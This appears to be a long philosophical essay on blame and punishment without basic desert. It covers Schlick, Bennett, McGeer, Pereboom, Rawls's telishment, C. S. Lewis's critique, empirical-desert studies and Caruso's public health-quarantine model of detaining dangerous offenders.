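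Anyone who believes in desert will find it odd that the decision to condemn a man should depend on the price of a clinic. It also depends on who hears about the condemnation. If a hundred other drinkers heard about it and each became 0.02 percentage points less likely to have a crash of the same kind, that would save 2 more units. The total for condemnation would fall to 1.5, making it better than treatment. As critics fear, the same saving could justify condemning the woman if the public mistook her for a drunk.

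### Dogs, dead people and a muddle-headed citizen

Schlick claimed to be describing what people ordinarily mean by responsibility. The libertarian philosopher C. A. Campbell tested that claim in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?* (1951) by comparing Schlick's account with what people ordinarily say. Punishing a dog that runs off with the chops meant for its master's lunch might well stop it from doing this again, but we don't think the dog is morally responsible. The same goes for a toddler who bites.

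Campbell thinks we let the dog off because we see its behaviour, but not our own, as a link in an unbroken chain of causes. A simpler explanation is that the dog cannot understand why it was wrong to take the chops. A follower of Schlick could accept this and count only influence that works through a person's understanding of moral reasons. That would exclude smacking a dog and most of what parents do to stop toddlers biting.

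This change does not help with another of Campbell's examples, a sincere but muddle-headed man who suffers greatly for what he takes to be his duty and endangers the public by doing it. He understands moral reasons, and we might want to pressure him to stop. But we wouldn't think him wicked, and we might even admire him.

Some people also seem to be to blame even though we can't influence them. Historians, for example, hold people responsible who died centuries ago. A defender of Schlick could say that it is enough if blame could *in principle* have influenced them. Bonicalzi argues along these lines that it need only be possible in theory to identify the person in whom the causes of the act came together. Campbell had considered a reply of this sort and thought it gave up the essence of Schlick's theory, that responsibility matters to us because we want to control what people do in future.

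Campbell seems right about this. If we learn that a dead general would have listened to criticism, we learn something about his abilities, but not whether blaming him now is useful. Condemning him might discourage living generals from acting as he did. But if his blame depended on that effect, he would be less to blame in a country where nobody read history.

Some living people are just as hard to influence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* points out that if only results matter, it would be better to flatter and cajole people who respond badly to criticism. A utilitarian can reply that we often do this, and that we still criticise them behind their backs, which usefully warns others about them. *Praise and Blame* objects that these people would then deserve criticism only in the way a faulty machine or a cracked mug does. The account also seems to get blame backwards,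 because a drunk driver who takes offence at criticism and drinks more would be less to blame than one who listens and is ashamed.

These examples count less against Smart than against Schlick, because Smart was recommending a way to use blame and did not claim that people already use it that way. In his 1984 book, Smart argues that the ordinary idea of free will is close to inconsistent, since people want a free act to come from the person's character and also to be undetermined. Alexander likewise accepts that most people would reject the philosophy behind his rule. If ordinary blame rests on a confusion, what people ordinarily say about dogs and dead generals is weak evidence against a replacement, though the replacement must still serve the purposes that blame serves for us.

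### Is usefulness the right kind of reason?

If someone offers you a thousand pounds to believe that the moon is made of cheese, you have a reason to want the belief but no reason to think it is true. Philosophers call the money the *wrong kind of reason* for believing something. Usefulness may likewise be the wrong kind of reason for blaming someone. If a woman tells her husband that she resents him for forgetting her birthday, and explains that resentment will help him remember it next year, he might wonder whether she resents him at all.

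Jonathan Bennett makes a similar objection in *Accountability (II)* (2008), after making a strong case for Schlick's view. He grants that the people we hold accountable are roughly those whom moral pressure can affect, so Schlick's followers draw the line in about the right place. They also give a reason for drawing it there, which many other compatibilists had not done. But he thinks they misdescribe blame, which involves something like hostility. Someone who applies moral pressure for its effects can be in a "perfectly sunlit frame of mind" and may have to fake the hostility.

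A follower of Schlick might answer that we would be better off without the hostility. Bennett replies that, by the same reasoning, we should stop feeling grateful to people who have been kind to us and just do whatever will encourage more kindness. No follower of Schlick recommends this, and Bennett thinks it would obviously be a mistake.

Smart's own advice strengthens the worry. He says that calling a man wicked suggests something like a yellow stain on his soul. Smart doesn't believe in such stains, but he thinks a utilitarian may sometimes use the word for its effect on other people. He compares this to a man whom cannibals are about to boil, who might usefully tell them that a coming eclipse is a sign of the gods' displeasure. Deception may be excusable when a life is at stake, but as a general policy for dealing with friends and neighbours it looks manipulative, and it would stop working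 once they found out.

In *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism*, Victoria McGeer attributes to Strawson a deeper objection to views like Schlick's. Philosophers who hold these views agree that we should blame only people who can think and decide for themselves. But when they recommend blame as a means of control, they treat those people as objects to manipulate and ignore the abilities that made blame appropriate.

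We can't become angry just because it would be useful, so it would not be enough to reply that we should be sincere because sincere anger has better effects than fake anger. Bennett points out that indignation and gratitude often do good, but that a wish to do good cannot produce them. He infers that if we want such feelings in our lives at all, we have to accept that we will sometimes not respond in the most useful way.

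### Justifying the practice

Manuel Vargas defends blame, and talk of desert, much as one might defend penalties in football. A referee gives a penalty because a defender handled the ball, without asking whether this particular penalty will improve the match, but penalties exist because football is better with them. In *What's desert got to do with it?* (2024), Ivan Bock describes Vargas as a *revisionist*. Vargas thinks that the ordinary idea of free will conflicts with determinism, and he proposes to change the idea rather than abandon responsibility. He argues that holding people responsible is justified because it makes them better moral agents. Children learn to notice moral reasons and act on them when parents and teachers praise and blame them, and adults need some of the same help.

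Most of the earlier objections look weaker against this view. No amount of blame would teach a dog to appreciate moral reasons, so dogs fall outside the practice, while toddlers enter it gradually. If we excused everyone who ignored criticism, people would learn to ignore it. And on this view, the drunk driver is to blame because of what he did, which was to take the car despite two warnings. This may be why Vargas, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds the division between desert-based and consequence-based approaches to blame too simple.

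Vargas's account has difficulty with the changed story, in which the drunk driver is already sorry, will never drive again and has nobody watching. If blame is there to make people better moral agents, and blaming him further will improve nobody, it isn't clear why we should go on. Vargas could reply that the practice would work less well if it allowed exceptions, because too many people would claim them. That might be true, but an exception nobody heard about seems unlikely to do much damage. The driver would also be suffering for the sake of the practice, which a sceptic may think no fairer than making him suffer because he deserves it.

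McGeer gives a fuller account of how blame could improve people, and she attributes it to P. F. Strawson. Strawson criticised "optimists" like Schlick for their "one-eyed utilitarianism". McGeer thinks he was only asking them to consider what their utilitarianism overlooked, though most of his readers have concluded that he rejected utilitarian thinking about blame altogether.

McGeer thinks resentment looks forward as well as back, because it calls for a reply. Suppose the injured cyclist is angry with the drunk driver. By being angry rather than just avoiding him, she treats him as someone who could do better. He may at first insist that her anger is unfair, but even this shows he knows she is holding him to a standard. If they keep talking, he may come to see what he did to her and apologise. She may then forgive him, which makes sense only because of what came before. McGeer says that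 exchanges like this *scaffold* our moral abilities, meaning that they develop and support them.

The exchange is unlikely to work if the cyclist treats it as a training exercise. McGeer compares blame to friendship, which makes the world better only if friends don't keep calculating whether it does. A utilitarian therefore has good reason to think like a friend most of the time. She can rely on what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls red lights, which are signs that she should stop and think. She would help a friend move to a new flat without hesitation, but a request to help move a dead body would be a red light. With blame, a red light might be a sign that someone is delusional and cannot understand what we are demanding of him. We then stop resenting him and consider how to treat or restrain him.

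This is much closer to ordinary blame than anything in Schlick or Smart. The cyclist feels real anger about what the driver did to her. But it differs from ordinary blame when the person blamed seems unable to respond. McGeer considers Robert Harris, a serial killer whose upbringing was horrific. She thinks we should hold him responsible, with some allowance for his history, because this might develop his rudimentary moral abilities. Many people who blame Harris would do so even if they were certain that he would never change, and they would not see their blame as an attempt to develop his moral abilities.

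It is also doubtful that Strawson held this view. McGeer can point to a passage where he says we may have good reason to drop or change such practices if they turn out not to work as we thought. But Bennett's version of Strawson explains the limits of blame without mentioning usefulness. We do not blame small children because they are not yet capable of normal adult relationships, and we do not blame people for accidents because accidents show no ill will. Strawson replied that Bennett's original essay had set out his position so well that he had little to add. This counts against McGeer's reading of Strawson, although her view could be right even if he did not hold it.

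### Blame as protest

McGeer's account keeps resentment and the thought that the wrongdoer merits it. Derk Pereboom can't accept this thought if it means basic desert, so he describes blame as a form of *moral protest*. The cyclist tells the driver that he knew the risk and had no right to impose it on her. She asks him why he did it and what he is going to do about it. Her protest has the aims Pereboom gives for answerability: protection, reconciliation and the wrongdoer's improvement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he bases the aim of protection on people's right to protect themselves against wrongdoing.

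Protest of this kind partly answers the worry about the wrong kind of reason. If I tell you that your house is on fire, I believe it because of the fire and say it because you need to get out. Similarly, the driver's conduct makes the cyclist's complaint true, and she makes the complaint because it may do good. She needn't pretend to believe that he is morally tainted. She could tell him exactly why she was protesting, and the protest would be just as effective, or perhaps more so.

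The earlier calculation would also come out differently if it counted the relationship between the driver and the cyclist as well as crashes. Treatment might stop him drinking without his ever having to face her. Suppose that protest causes 1 unit of harm through distress, as condemnation did, and that a reconciliation between them offsets 2 units. Treatment followed by a protest that led to reconciliation would then leave a total harm of 1.5, compared with 2.5 for treatment alone. These figures are invented too, and nobody knows how to measure a reconciliation. But they show that a person who cares only about results need not prefer treatment alone to treatment followed by protest.

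Pereboom's blame still differs from the ordinary kind. When the driver is already as sorry as he can be and nobody else will hear about it, Pereboom has no reason to go on protesting, and he would regard that as the right result. Protest also doesn't require anger, though whether people could replace anger with protest is partly a question for psychologists. If the driver listened to the cyclist, saw that she was right, made amends and never drank again, all without feeling any pain, Pereboom would think nothing had gone wrong, but many cyclists with a broken leg would think the driver had got off lightly.

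## Without desert, what protects the innocent and limits punishment?

An outcome-focused response may be too lenient on the driver who makes amends without pain, but it can also be too harsh. If only results matter, it isn't obvious why the state should stop at treating him, or why it should act against him rather than somebody else. For retributivists, desert both justifies punishing the guilty and forbids punishing the innocent, or punishing anyone more than their wrong deserves.

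People who accept the ban but reject the reason are called *negative retributivists*. They see nothing good in the drunk driver's suffering and would let him off if punishing him achieved nothing, but they hold that any sentence he receives must not exceed what he deserves. In *Putting Desert in Its Place*, Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013) describe how this could work for an armed robber called Joe. He can be held for up to nine years, the most he deserves, but the authorities release him earlier if he is unlikely to reoffend. The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law in most American states, has moved in a similar direction. According to *The Disutility of Injustice* (Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig, 2010), its revised text lets judges pursue deterrence and rehabilitation only within limits set by the offence and the offender's blameworthiness.

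Responsibility sceptics can't simply adopt this rule, though it seems to offer what they need. If nobody may be punished more than they deserve, and nobody deserves any punishment, then the state may not punish anyone. Some sceptics would welcome that. But the rule then protects the drunk driver exactly as much as the woman who had the seizure, so it gives no reason to treat them differently. A sceptic who thinks the state may do things to him that it must not do to her needs a different reason.

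### A scapegoat and a stolen T-shirt

The philosopher E. F. Carritt described the problem in 1947, in a passage quoted in *Two Concepts of Rules* (Rawls, 1955). In his scenario, a very cruel crime has become common, and the police can't catch any of the criminals. Officials could frame an innocent man and hang him as an example. If everyone thought he was guilty, his death would deter people just as well as a real criminal's.

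Suppose the crime is murder and, to use invented figures, five more people will die if the officials do nothing. Hanging the scapegoat would reduce the deaths to one. But if the truth came out, people would stop trusting the courts and helping the police, and 20 more people would die as a result.

| What the officials do | Scapegoat | Further murders | Expected deaths from exposure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
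| Nothing | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Frame him, with a 10% chance of exposure | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Frame him, with a 20% chance of exposure | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

If only the number of deaths matters, the officials should frame the innocent man whenever the chance of exposure is below 15%. Most people think framing him would be wrong even if there were no chance of exposure.

Courts can also punish a guilty person too harshly. Suppose a city has 10,000 petty thefts a year, each doing 1 unit of harm. If the courts fine 500 thieves, doing 2 units of harm to each, thefts fall to 8,000 and the total harm is 9,000 units. If they instead send one man to prison for twenty years for stealing a T-shirt, he suffers 3,000 units of harm, but everyone hears about it and thefts fall to 1,000, so the total is 4,000. The man did steal the T-shirt, so a rule against punishing the innocent doesn't protect him.

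Real punishments probably don't work like this. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein cite a summary of research by the criminologist Michael Tonry, who found that making punishments more severe adds little or nothing to deterrence. This is reassuring about actual thieves, but it means their protection depends on how well other people respond to threats.

### Lewis and the cure without end

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, thought that such results were unavoidable once people gave up desert. Lewis, in *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, attacks the view that the only proper reasons to punish are to deter others and to reform the criminal. His argument goes roughly like this:

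1. A sentence can be just or unjust only because the person deserves it or doesn't.
2. About a deterrent we ask only whether it deters, and about a cure only whether it cures.
3. So if we consider only deterrence and cure, we no longer ask whether what we do to the criminal is just.

Lewis thinks that abandoning desert would change who decides on sentences. He argues that anyone may have an opinion about what a thief deserves, but only experts can say what deters or cures. When juries in eighteenth-century England found the penalties too cruel, he points out, they refused to convict. Without desert, if an ordinary citizen complained that a sentence was hideously unjust, the experts could reply that desert was not at issue and cite their statistics.

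Replacing punishment with treatment would also change how long sentences last, because treatment continues until the people administering it say it has worked, with no limit set by what the offender deserves. The drunk driver might have deserved six months for the broken leg, but if his drinking proved hard to treat, doctors could hold him for ten years. He would still lose his home, his friends and his liberty, even if this were called treatment. Lewis adds that a government could classify inconvenient beliefs as illnesses. One school of psychology already regarded religion as a neurosis, and he imagined Christians being confined in institutions without anyone having to call it persecution.

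Lewis's first premise is too strong. Governments quarantine, conscript and tax people, and we can ask whether these measures are just without supposing that anyone deserves them. If a hospital kept a woman in isolation for a month after she had stopped being infectious, it would wrong her, even though her isolation was never based on desert. Desert is therefore not the only thing that connects compulsory treatment with justice. Believing in desert doesn't guarantee mild sentences either, as the English juries knew.

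But Lewis's worry about endless cures does not depend on that premise. Anyone who wants to detain offenders until they are safe needs to say who decides when they are safe, how they can challenge the decision, and what happens to those who never become safe. Lewis also objects that compulsory cures insult us by classing us with infants and domestic animals, a complaint that Herbert Morris later developed into a defence of a right to be punished.

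### Could a utilitarian accept the scapegoat?

J. J. C. Smart considered a similar case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. A sheriff can prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people only by framing an innocent man. Smart thought such cases were very unlikely, but he admitted that a utilitarian sheriff would have to frame the man, and said he was not happy with this conclusion. He also pointed out that his opponents have to accept an unpleasant conclusion too, that the sheriff should let hundreds of people die.

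Smart has a point, and many people who would never frame a man to save three lives may hesitate when hundreds are at stake. But most responsibility sceptics would find this reply awkward to use. They think retribution is unfair because wrongdoers lack ultimate control, and the scapegoat has even less control over his fate than a murderer does, since he didn't commit the crime. If this unfairness counts against hanging the murderer, it must count at least as much against hanging the scapegoat.

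Rawls tries to show that a utilitarian need not accept Carritt's conclusion. In his example, a boy asks his father why a man went to jail yesterday, and the father says that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. When the boy asks why people put other people in jail at all, the father says it is to keep everyone safe. A judge answers the first kind of question by looking back at what the man did, while a legislator answers the second by looking ahead to the law's effects. So even if legislators choose laws entirely for their good results, they can choose laws that forbid judges to punish the innocent.

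Carritt's critics and defenders should therefore ask whether a society would do well to give officials the power to frame people. In this imaginary institution, which Rawls calls *telishment*, officials may frame an innocent man during a wave of similar crimes if they think it would be best for society. But it would be hard to stop them from abusing this power, and because everyone would know it existed, people could not tell whether a convicted man was guilty or whether they might be next. Rawls compares punishment to a system of prices that gives people a reason to avoid certain acts, and penalising people who have done nothing is like changing those prices at random.

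This is a good argument against setting up telishment, but it doesn't settle what the sheriff should do tonight. He has no legal power to frame anyone, and if he cares only about results, he may decide to break the rule once and keep quiet. Rawls would say that the office of sheriff does not allow him to reason like that. This is true, but a utilitarian still needs to explain why the sheriff should respect the limits of his office when breaking them would do more good. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare also raise the question of whether utilitarian considerations would definitely rule out telishment. Rawls himself claims only that it is very unlikely to be worth having.

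The British philosopher W. D. Ross considered the reply that punishing innocent people would not really do the most good, but it did not satisfy him. As Bülow (2026) explains in *Ross om bestraffning*, Ross thought there was something fundamentally wrong with a moral theory that could permit such punishment even in principle.

Rawls's account gives less protection to the man who stole the T-shirt. In a footnote, Rawls argues that utilitarian legislators would set heavier penalties for worse crimes, because a thief who faces the same sentence for a T-shirt as for a robbery has no reason to stop at the T-shirt. He adds that they would keep penalties as low as possible, since punishment is itself an evil. But the first argument would allow twenty years for the T-shirt if robbery carried thirty. And "as low as possible" must mean the lowest penalty that prevents enough crime, which in the invented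 city is fairly high.

Sceptics can use Rawls's distinction with one change. He argues that people who break good laws deserve their punishment, because what they did was wrong. A sceptic can agree that the act was wrong but deny that the offender deserves to suffer. The judge would then say only that the driver broke a rule that everyone has reason to want, and that the rule sets the penalty.

### Choices and rights

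The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in essays collected as *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), agreed that the general aim of punishment is to prevent crime, but he thought fairness should limit whom we punish. One of his reasons was that people can plan their lives if the law punishes only those who could have obeyed it and chose not to. They can then predict when the law will interfere with them and usually make sure that it doesn't. The woman in our example could have done nothing to stay out of prison under a law that punished people for unforeseeable seizures, just as the scapegoat could have done nothing to avoid punishment.

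Hart's argument depends on people being able to respond to reasons, but not on basic desert. The drunk driver may not have made himself the kind of man who ignores warnings, but a law that gives warnings is still valuable to him and to everyone else. So a sceptic can explain why it matters that he had a choice and she didn't.

Hart's argument protects the innocent better than it limits sentences. If every shop had a sign saying that theft carries twenty years, people could easily plan around it. Also, if being able to plan is just one good among others, the sheriff could weigh it against hundreds of lives. To forbid this, Hart's supporters must treat a fair opportunity to avoid punishment as each person's right.

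People could have rights like this without deserving anything, just as babies have a right not to be killed. If a sleepwalker comes at you with a knife, you may push him away, and perhaps injure him if you have to, although he deserves none of it. But you may not break his arm if a push would be enough, and you may not use your neighbour as a shield. The right to defend yourself limits whom you may harm and how much, and neither limit depends on desert. Pereboom already relies on a right of self-protection to justify moral protest, so he can appeal to it here.

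Lewis asks why anyone should sacrifice him for the good of society unless he deserves it. A defender of rights can answer that nobody should. The scapegoat threatens nobody, so the right of self-defence gives no reason to harm him. The thief threatens a few T-shirts, and protecting them could not justify twenty years in prison. But the same reasoning rules out much ordinary deterrence, since a sentence meant to frighten *other* drunk drivers is not defence against the driver being sentenced.

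Bülow reports that Ross had a different explanation of why the state may punish the guilty, which is that criminals partly forfeit their own rights by violating other people's. Forfeiture would allow some punishment for deterrence, but Ross did not think it made the criminal's suffering good. However, a sceptic will ask how someone can lose his rights through an act whose causes were beyond his control. If the answer is that he knew what he was doing and it is therefore fair to punish him, forfeiture begins to look like a form of desert.

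Self-defence suits sceptics better, but its limits depend on how dangerous people are. Some dangerous people have committed no crime, and some will always be dangerous. The quarantine model has to account for both cases.

### Keeping desert because people believe in it

In *The Utility of Desert* (1997), the lawyer Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley give a reason to keep desert in the law that even someone who cares only about results could accept. They argue that the law prevents crime partly through its moral credibility. If people think courts give offenders what they deserve, they are more likely to report crimes, testify, and trust the law when they aren't sure whether something is wrong. If sentences seem unjust, people cooperate less. The argument depends on what the public thinks offenders deserve, which Robinson calls *empirical desert*, not on whether anyone really deserves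 punishment.

Robinson and colleagues tested the idea by asking 59 people how they would act in various situations, with answers on a nine-point scale. The participants then read about seven real cases in which the outcome was much harsher or more lenient than most people think right. In one, a man got eight years for importing seafood in plastic instead of cardboard containers. In another, a serial rapist went free because his father was a diplomat. They then answered the same questions again, imagining that they lived under a legal system that produced these results. Their average willingness to give the police a gun they had found in an alley fell from 6.66 to 5.56, and their willingness to go back and pay a forgotten restaurant bill fell from 7.15 to 5.71.

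People who answer the same questions twice may guess what the researchers want, so Robinson and colleagues ran a second study in which 207 people answered only once. Those who had read the shocking cases gave less cooperative answers to six of the eight questions than those who had read about more ordinary sentences. But both studies measured only what people said they would do. Robinson and colleagues also concede that people might decide not to go back to the restaurant because they fear an arbitrary legal system, rather than because they have lost respect for it.

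An experiment by Elizabeth Mullen and Janice Nadler, which Robinson and colleagues describe, measured actual behaviour. In it, 137 students read that a court had either convicted or acquitted a doctor accused of performing an illegal late abortion. Students with strong pro-choice views were considerably more likely to take the researchers' pen if they had read about a conviction. This suggests that a verdict people find immoral can make them slightly less honest, at least briefly.

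Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein found much weaker effects. In two experiments, with 236 and 289 people, some participants read about unjust sentences, including twenty years for stealing a T-shirt even though the thief had apologised and paid for it. They were not significantly less willing to obey the law or cooperate with it than participants who read about reasonable sentences. In another study, law students who read about unjust laws or an unpunished wrongdoer said they were slightly more likely to break the law, scoring about 38 on a scale compared with 35 for other students. The difference had disappeared among those who answered seven to ten days later.

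They also question whether the public has a shared view for the law to follow. Robinson and Kurzban's *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* reports wide agreement about violence, theft and fraud. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein also found fairly strong agreement when they asked people to rank crimes by seriousness, but not when they asked for specific sentences. For a case about a baby who died in a car, about 95% of answers ranged from two weeks in prison to the death penalty. A judge can't work out from a ranking how severe the whole scale should be, and Rawls's footnote had the same problem.

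*The Criminogenic Effects of Damaging Criminal Law's Moral Credibility* (Robinson and Holcomb, 2022) defends the original claim with historical examples, such as the growth of lawbreaking in America under Prohibition and in Berlin during the Soviet blockade. But the food shortage gave Berliners a reason to use the black market whatever they thought of the courts. Several of the surveys the paper cites are about trust in governments and officials, not about whether sentences match what people deserve. Overall, the evidence makes it plausible that shockingly unjust sentences reduce cooperation somewhat, but not that small departures from desert do so, or that the harm usually lasts.

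Even if Robinson and Darley are right, their argument would help the thief more than the scapegoat. Twenty years in prison for stealing a T-shirt would outrage people, but everyone believes the scapegoat is guilty, so hanging him might improve the law's reputation. Their argument can also require punishment that a sceptic thinks nobody deserves, because people also lose respect for courts that are too lenient. And it depends on the public continuing to believe in desert. Robinson and Darley (2007), in *Intuitions of Justice*, doubt that this belief would be easy to change, because people with very different lives have such similar intuitions about serious crimes that experience seems to have little effect on those intuitions.

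## Can dangerous people be restrained without being punished?

A woman who catches cholera may have done nothing wrong, but doctors may still isolate her until she can no longer infect anyone. Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso think the state may restrain dangerous offenders for much the same reason, even if nobody deserves to suffer. Caruso, in *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*, sets out the argument in four steps:

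1. Criminals are not responsible for their crimes in the sense that involves basic desert.
2. Many carriers of dangerous diseases are not responsible for their illness in any sense.
3. We may still quarantine some of these carriers, because people have a right to protect themselves and others.
4. For similar reasons, we may detain a dangerous criminal even if he is not responsible for his crime in the basic-desert sense.

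Pereboom and Caruso prefer to defend quarantine by the right of self-defence, which gives the state no reason to hang a scapegoat, rather than by quarantine's overall results. Under their *principle of least infringement*, the state may do no more harm than protection requires. In *Rejecting Retributivism*, Caruso (2023) points out that we don't quarantine people for the common cold, and he thinks some minor offences may justify only monitoring.

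The comparison also affects how the state should treat people while it detains them. If a city isolated cholera patients but refused to treat them to avoid a small tax rise, it would be acting unfairly, since the patients lose their freedom for everyone else's benefit. Pereboom and Caruso conclude that the state must likewise try to rehabilitate offenders and release them once they are no longer dangerous. Being unable to rehabilitate someone is no reason to make his life more miserable than security requires. Caruso also adopts Norway's *principle of normality*, under which prisoners lose their liberty but keep their other rights, such as the rights to vote, study and phone their families.

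C. S. Lewis thought compulsory cures treated adults like animals. To avoid this, Pereboom and Caruso would start with methods that give offenders reasons to change. For example, a man might describe an assault to a group, who would help him notice the excuses he made to himself at the time. If such methods failed, doctors could offer treatments that make someone better able to respond to reasons, such as antidepressants for uncontrollable rage. Brain surgery would come last, if at all, and only with the offender's consent. This partly answers Lewis's complaint, but consent is not very free when the alternative to surgery is lifelong detention.

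Caruso adds a public-health part to the model. Health services need quarantine only when they have failed to prevent an outbreak, and he thinks the justice system should likewise concentrate on preventing crime, by dealing with causes such as poverty, childhood abuse, homelessness, addiction and untreated mental illness. He regards this as a matter of justice as well as safety, because everyone should have enough of six things a decent life requires: health, reasoning, self-determination, attachment to others, personal security and respect. A retributivist could support all these policies, but Caruso thinks it is a mistake to decide what individuals are accountable for without considering how unjust their society is.

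### What happens to the two drivers?

We already stop people from driving because of poor eyesight or certain medical conditions, and we don't think of this as punishment. Caruso argues in *Retributivism, free will skepticism and the public health-quarantine model* that the state can restrict drunk drivers on the same ground. The woman who had the seizure might lose her licence until doctors had her condition under control, and the drunk driver might lose his until he had his drinking under control.

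Pereboom and Caruso note that a single offence on the road may carry little risk, but that the risks add up. If each drunken trip has a 1 in 2,000 chance of injuring someone, a man who makes 200 trips has nearly a 10% chance of injuring someone. So Pereboom and Caruso would allow higher fines for repeat offenders and eventually the loss of their licences. If a drunk driver kept driving without a licence, the state could supervise him more closely, and detain him only if nothing milder worked. He might also choose to take Antabuse, a drug that makes people violently ill if they drink.

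The model treats the two drivers more alike than most people would, but not exactly alike. The man was able to respond to reasons when he took the car, so he, unlike the woman, is still answerable to the cyclist.

Michael Corrado, a legal scholar who also rejects basic desert, thinks this difference between people matters more than the model allows. He says we leave people with HIV free because the threat of punishment is enough to stop them from infecting others. Caruso agrees that they should be free, but because they can take precautions, which means quarantine would not be the least restrictive way to protect people. If a carrier refused to take precautions, quarantine might be justified, as it was for "Typhoid Mary", who would not wash her hands or stop working as a cook. This seems a good reply, and it gives the drunk driver a chance to change before anyone locks him up.

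### Must the state wait for a crime?

If danger is enough to justify detention, the state may have no reason to wait until someone commits a crime. Pereboom and Caruso imagine a man who has been drugged against his will and is virtually certain to murder at least one person in the next week. There is no antidote, and he is too strong for monitoring to work. Almost everyone would agree to lock him up for the week. They then imagine that a reliable brain scan shows that another man, who has taken no drug, is virtually certain to commit rape and murder soon. They think their model might allow the state to detain him too, in comfortable conditions, though the risk that governments would abuse this power might be reason enough to forbid it.

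Corrado would detain the drugged man, because the drug stops him from responding to reasons. The law already lets doctors detain some people whose mental illness makes them dangerous and unable to obey the law. But Corrado thinks the state would have far too much power if it could detain competent people whenever it could reliably predict that they would do harm.

Caruso's later work goes a long way towards accepting this. He adopts Jean Floud and Warren Young's idea of a *presumption of harmlessness*, which protects people who have committed no crime from preventive detention, just as the presumption of innocence protects them from punishment. In practically all real cases, he says, the state should leave competent people free until they break the law. (Many of them will already have broken it by the time anyone notices the danger. A would-be school shooter who posts his plans online may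 be committing a crime by posting them.)

One of his reasons is that tests for dangerousness make too many mistakes. Suppose that 100 people in a city of 100,000 are going to commit a serious violent crime, and that a test is right about 90% of the dangerous people and 90% of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 dangerous people and 9,990 harmless ones. If the state detained everyone who tested positive, more than 99% of the detainees would be harmless.

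This is a strong argument against using such a test, but it would get weaker as tests improved. Caruso also argues that a competent person might still listen to reason, and that we should leave him free to do so. This supports the presumption even when predictions are fairly good. A sceptic can add H. L. A. Hart's point that people can plan their lives if the law leaves them alone until they choose to break it. Neither argument makes the presumption absolute, and Caruso doesn't claim otherwise.

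The philosopher John Lemos has a related worry about trials. If criminals deserve detention no more than anyone else does, it seems unfair to make them bear the whole burden of preventing crime. Courts might as well convict on weaker evidence, which would catch more criminals but also more innocent people. Pereboom and Caruso reply that the right of self-defence does not extend to harmless people. But a trial is how we find out who is harmless, and health officials often isolate people on much weaker evidence than a criminal court requires. Pereboom and Caruso accept that the standard of proof might fall slightly under their model, and they add that a wrongly convicted person would at least be treated less harshly than prisoners are today.

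### How long can detention last?

Pereboom and Caruso would monitor a non-violent shoplifter who could never be reformed, rather than detain him. A man who gets into a fight every few months, but never does worse than bruise someone, is a harder case. A curfew or a ban from pubs might be enough. Their model allows detention only for a serious threat, so if those measures failed, someone would have to decide whether the minor injuries he was likely to cause over a lifetime were serious enough to detain him.

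For people who remain seriously violent, the model allows indefinite detention. Caruso would limit sentences to about 20 years and allow extensions only in exceptional cases, and the state would have to prove at regular intervals that the person was still dangerous. Norway has a similar system. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people there in 2011, got the maximum sentence of 21 years, which the state can extend by five years at a time. Caruso points out that a retributivist would probably hold him at least as long. In the United States, one in seven prisoners is serving a life sentence or one too long to outlive, although American law has long been committed to proportionate punishment. Many of these prisoners would go free under Caruso's model, since people usually become less dangerous as they get older.

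Caruso is probably right that a government that fully followed his model would detain fewer people than American prisons do. But Chloë Kennedy, another critic, notes that parole boards tend to be cautious and are not free from bias. If a board releases a man who then kills someone, the public hears about it, but nobody finds out that a man still in prison would have been harmless. Caruso would address this with structured risk assessments, which he says are more accurate than the personal judgement of psychiatrists and parole boards. Even with an accurate assessment, a board would still have to decide how much risk the public should accept.

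Corrado would replace quarantine with what he calls *correction*, which Lemos (2024) explains in *Free Will Skepticism, Quarantine, and Corrections*. Only competent people who had broken a clearly written law, or clearly shown that they intended to harm someone, could go to prison. Sentences would be fairly short, with fixed limits, and longer for repeat offenders. But prison would be deliberately harsh. Corrado compares the harshness to the blows in boxing, which are essential to the sport, and contrasts it with a surgeon's cutting, which she would gladly avoid if she could. The harshness is supposed to make offenders think about how they live. They would leave when their sentences ended, whether or not they had decided to change. Because they did not deserve this treatment, the state would pay them compensation, as it pays people whose land it takes to build a road.

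The drunk driver might prefer correction to quarantine, because he could spend three unpleasant months in prison and go home with compensation instead of waiting for a psychologist to declare him safe. But correction deliberately makes him suffer although he does not deserve it. Corrado says this is partly for the driver's own benefit, which the driver may well doubt. Compensating people for harsh treatment also seems odd if the harshness is meant to deter them from returning to prison.

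Corrado argues that rational, well-informed people would choose correction because it limits the state's power. Lemos doubts this. He says that most people are unlikely ever to be detained, and that quarantine would give them more protection from crime. Those whom the state detained by mistake would live in comfort and could expect to leave fairly soon, particularly if independent health professionals made the decisions. His argument depends a good deal on such mistakes being easy to correct.

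Lemos thinks that neither model protects people well enough, and that we should live as if we had the free will that desert requires. Under his position, which he calls *weak retributivism*, punishment must do some good and must not exceed what the person deserves, much as in negative retributivism. But he admits there is not enough evidence that anyone has this kind of free will. His proposal is attractive as a limit on what the state may do, but less so as a reason to make someone suffer, since the person may not deserve it at all. A sceptic could accept fixed limits, which are the better part of Corrado's proposal, without pretending to believe in desert.

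### Murderers who are no longer dangerous

Caruso discusses an imaginary man who beats someone to death and then completes two years of treatment that is almost certain to stop him from doing it again. Keeping him in prison any longer would not deter anyone else. On Caruso's model, keeping him there would be unjust, although many people would be appalled to see him released.

A murderer might not be dangerous even at the start. Suppose a man kills his rich aunt for her money, has no other relatives and would never hurt anyone for any other reason. The model seems to give the state no ground for detaining him at all. In practice nobody could be sure that he was harmless, and his having killed once for money is a good reason to worry. But if he is detained for years, it will be because of our doubts about him and not because he killed his aunt. This will not satisfy someone who thinks her murder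 matters in itself.

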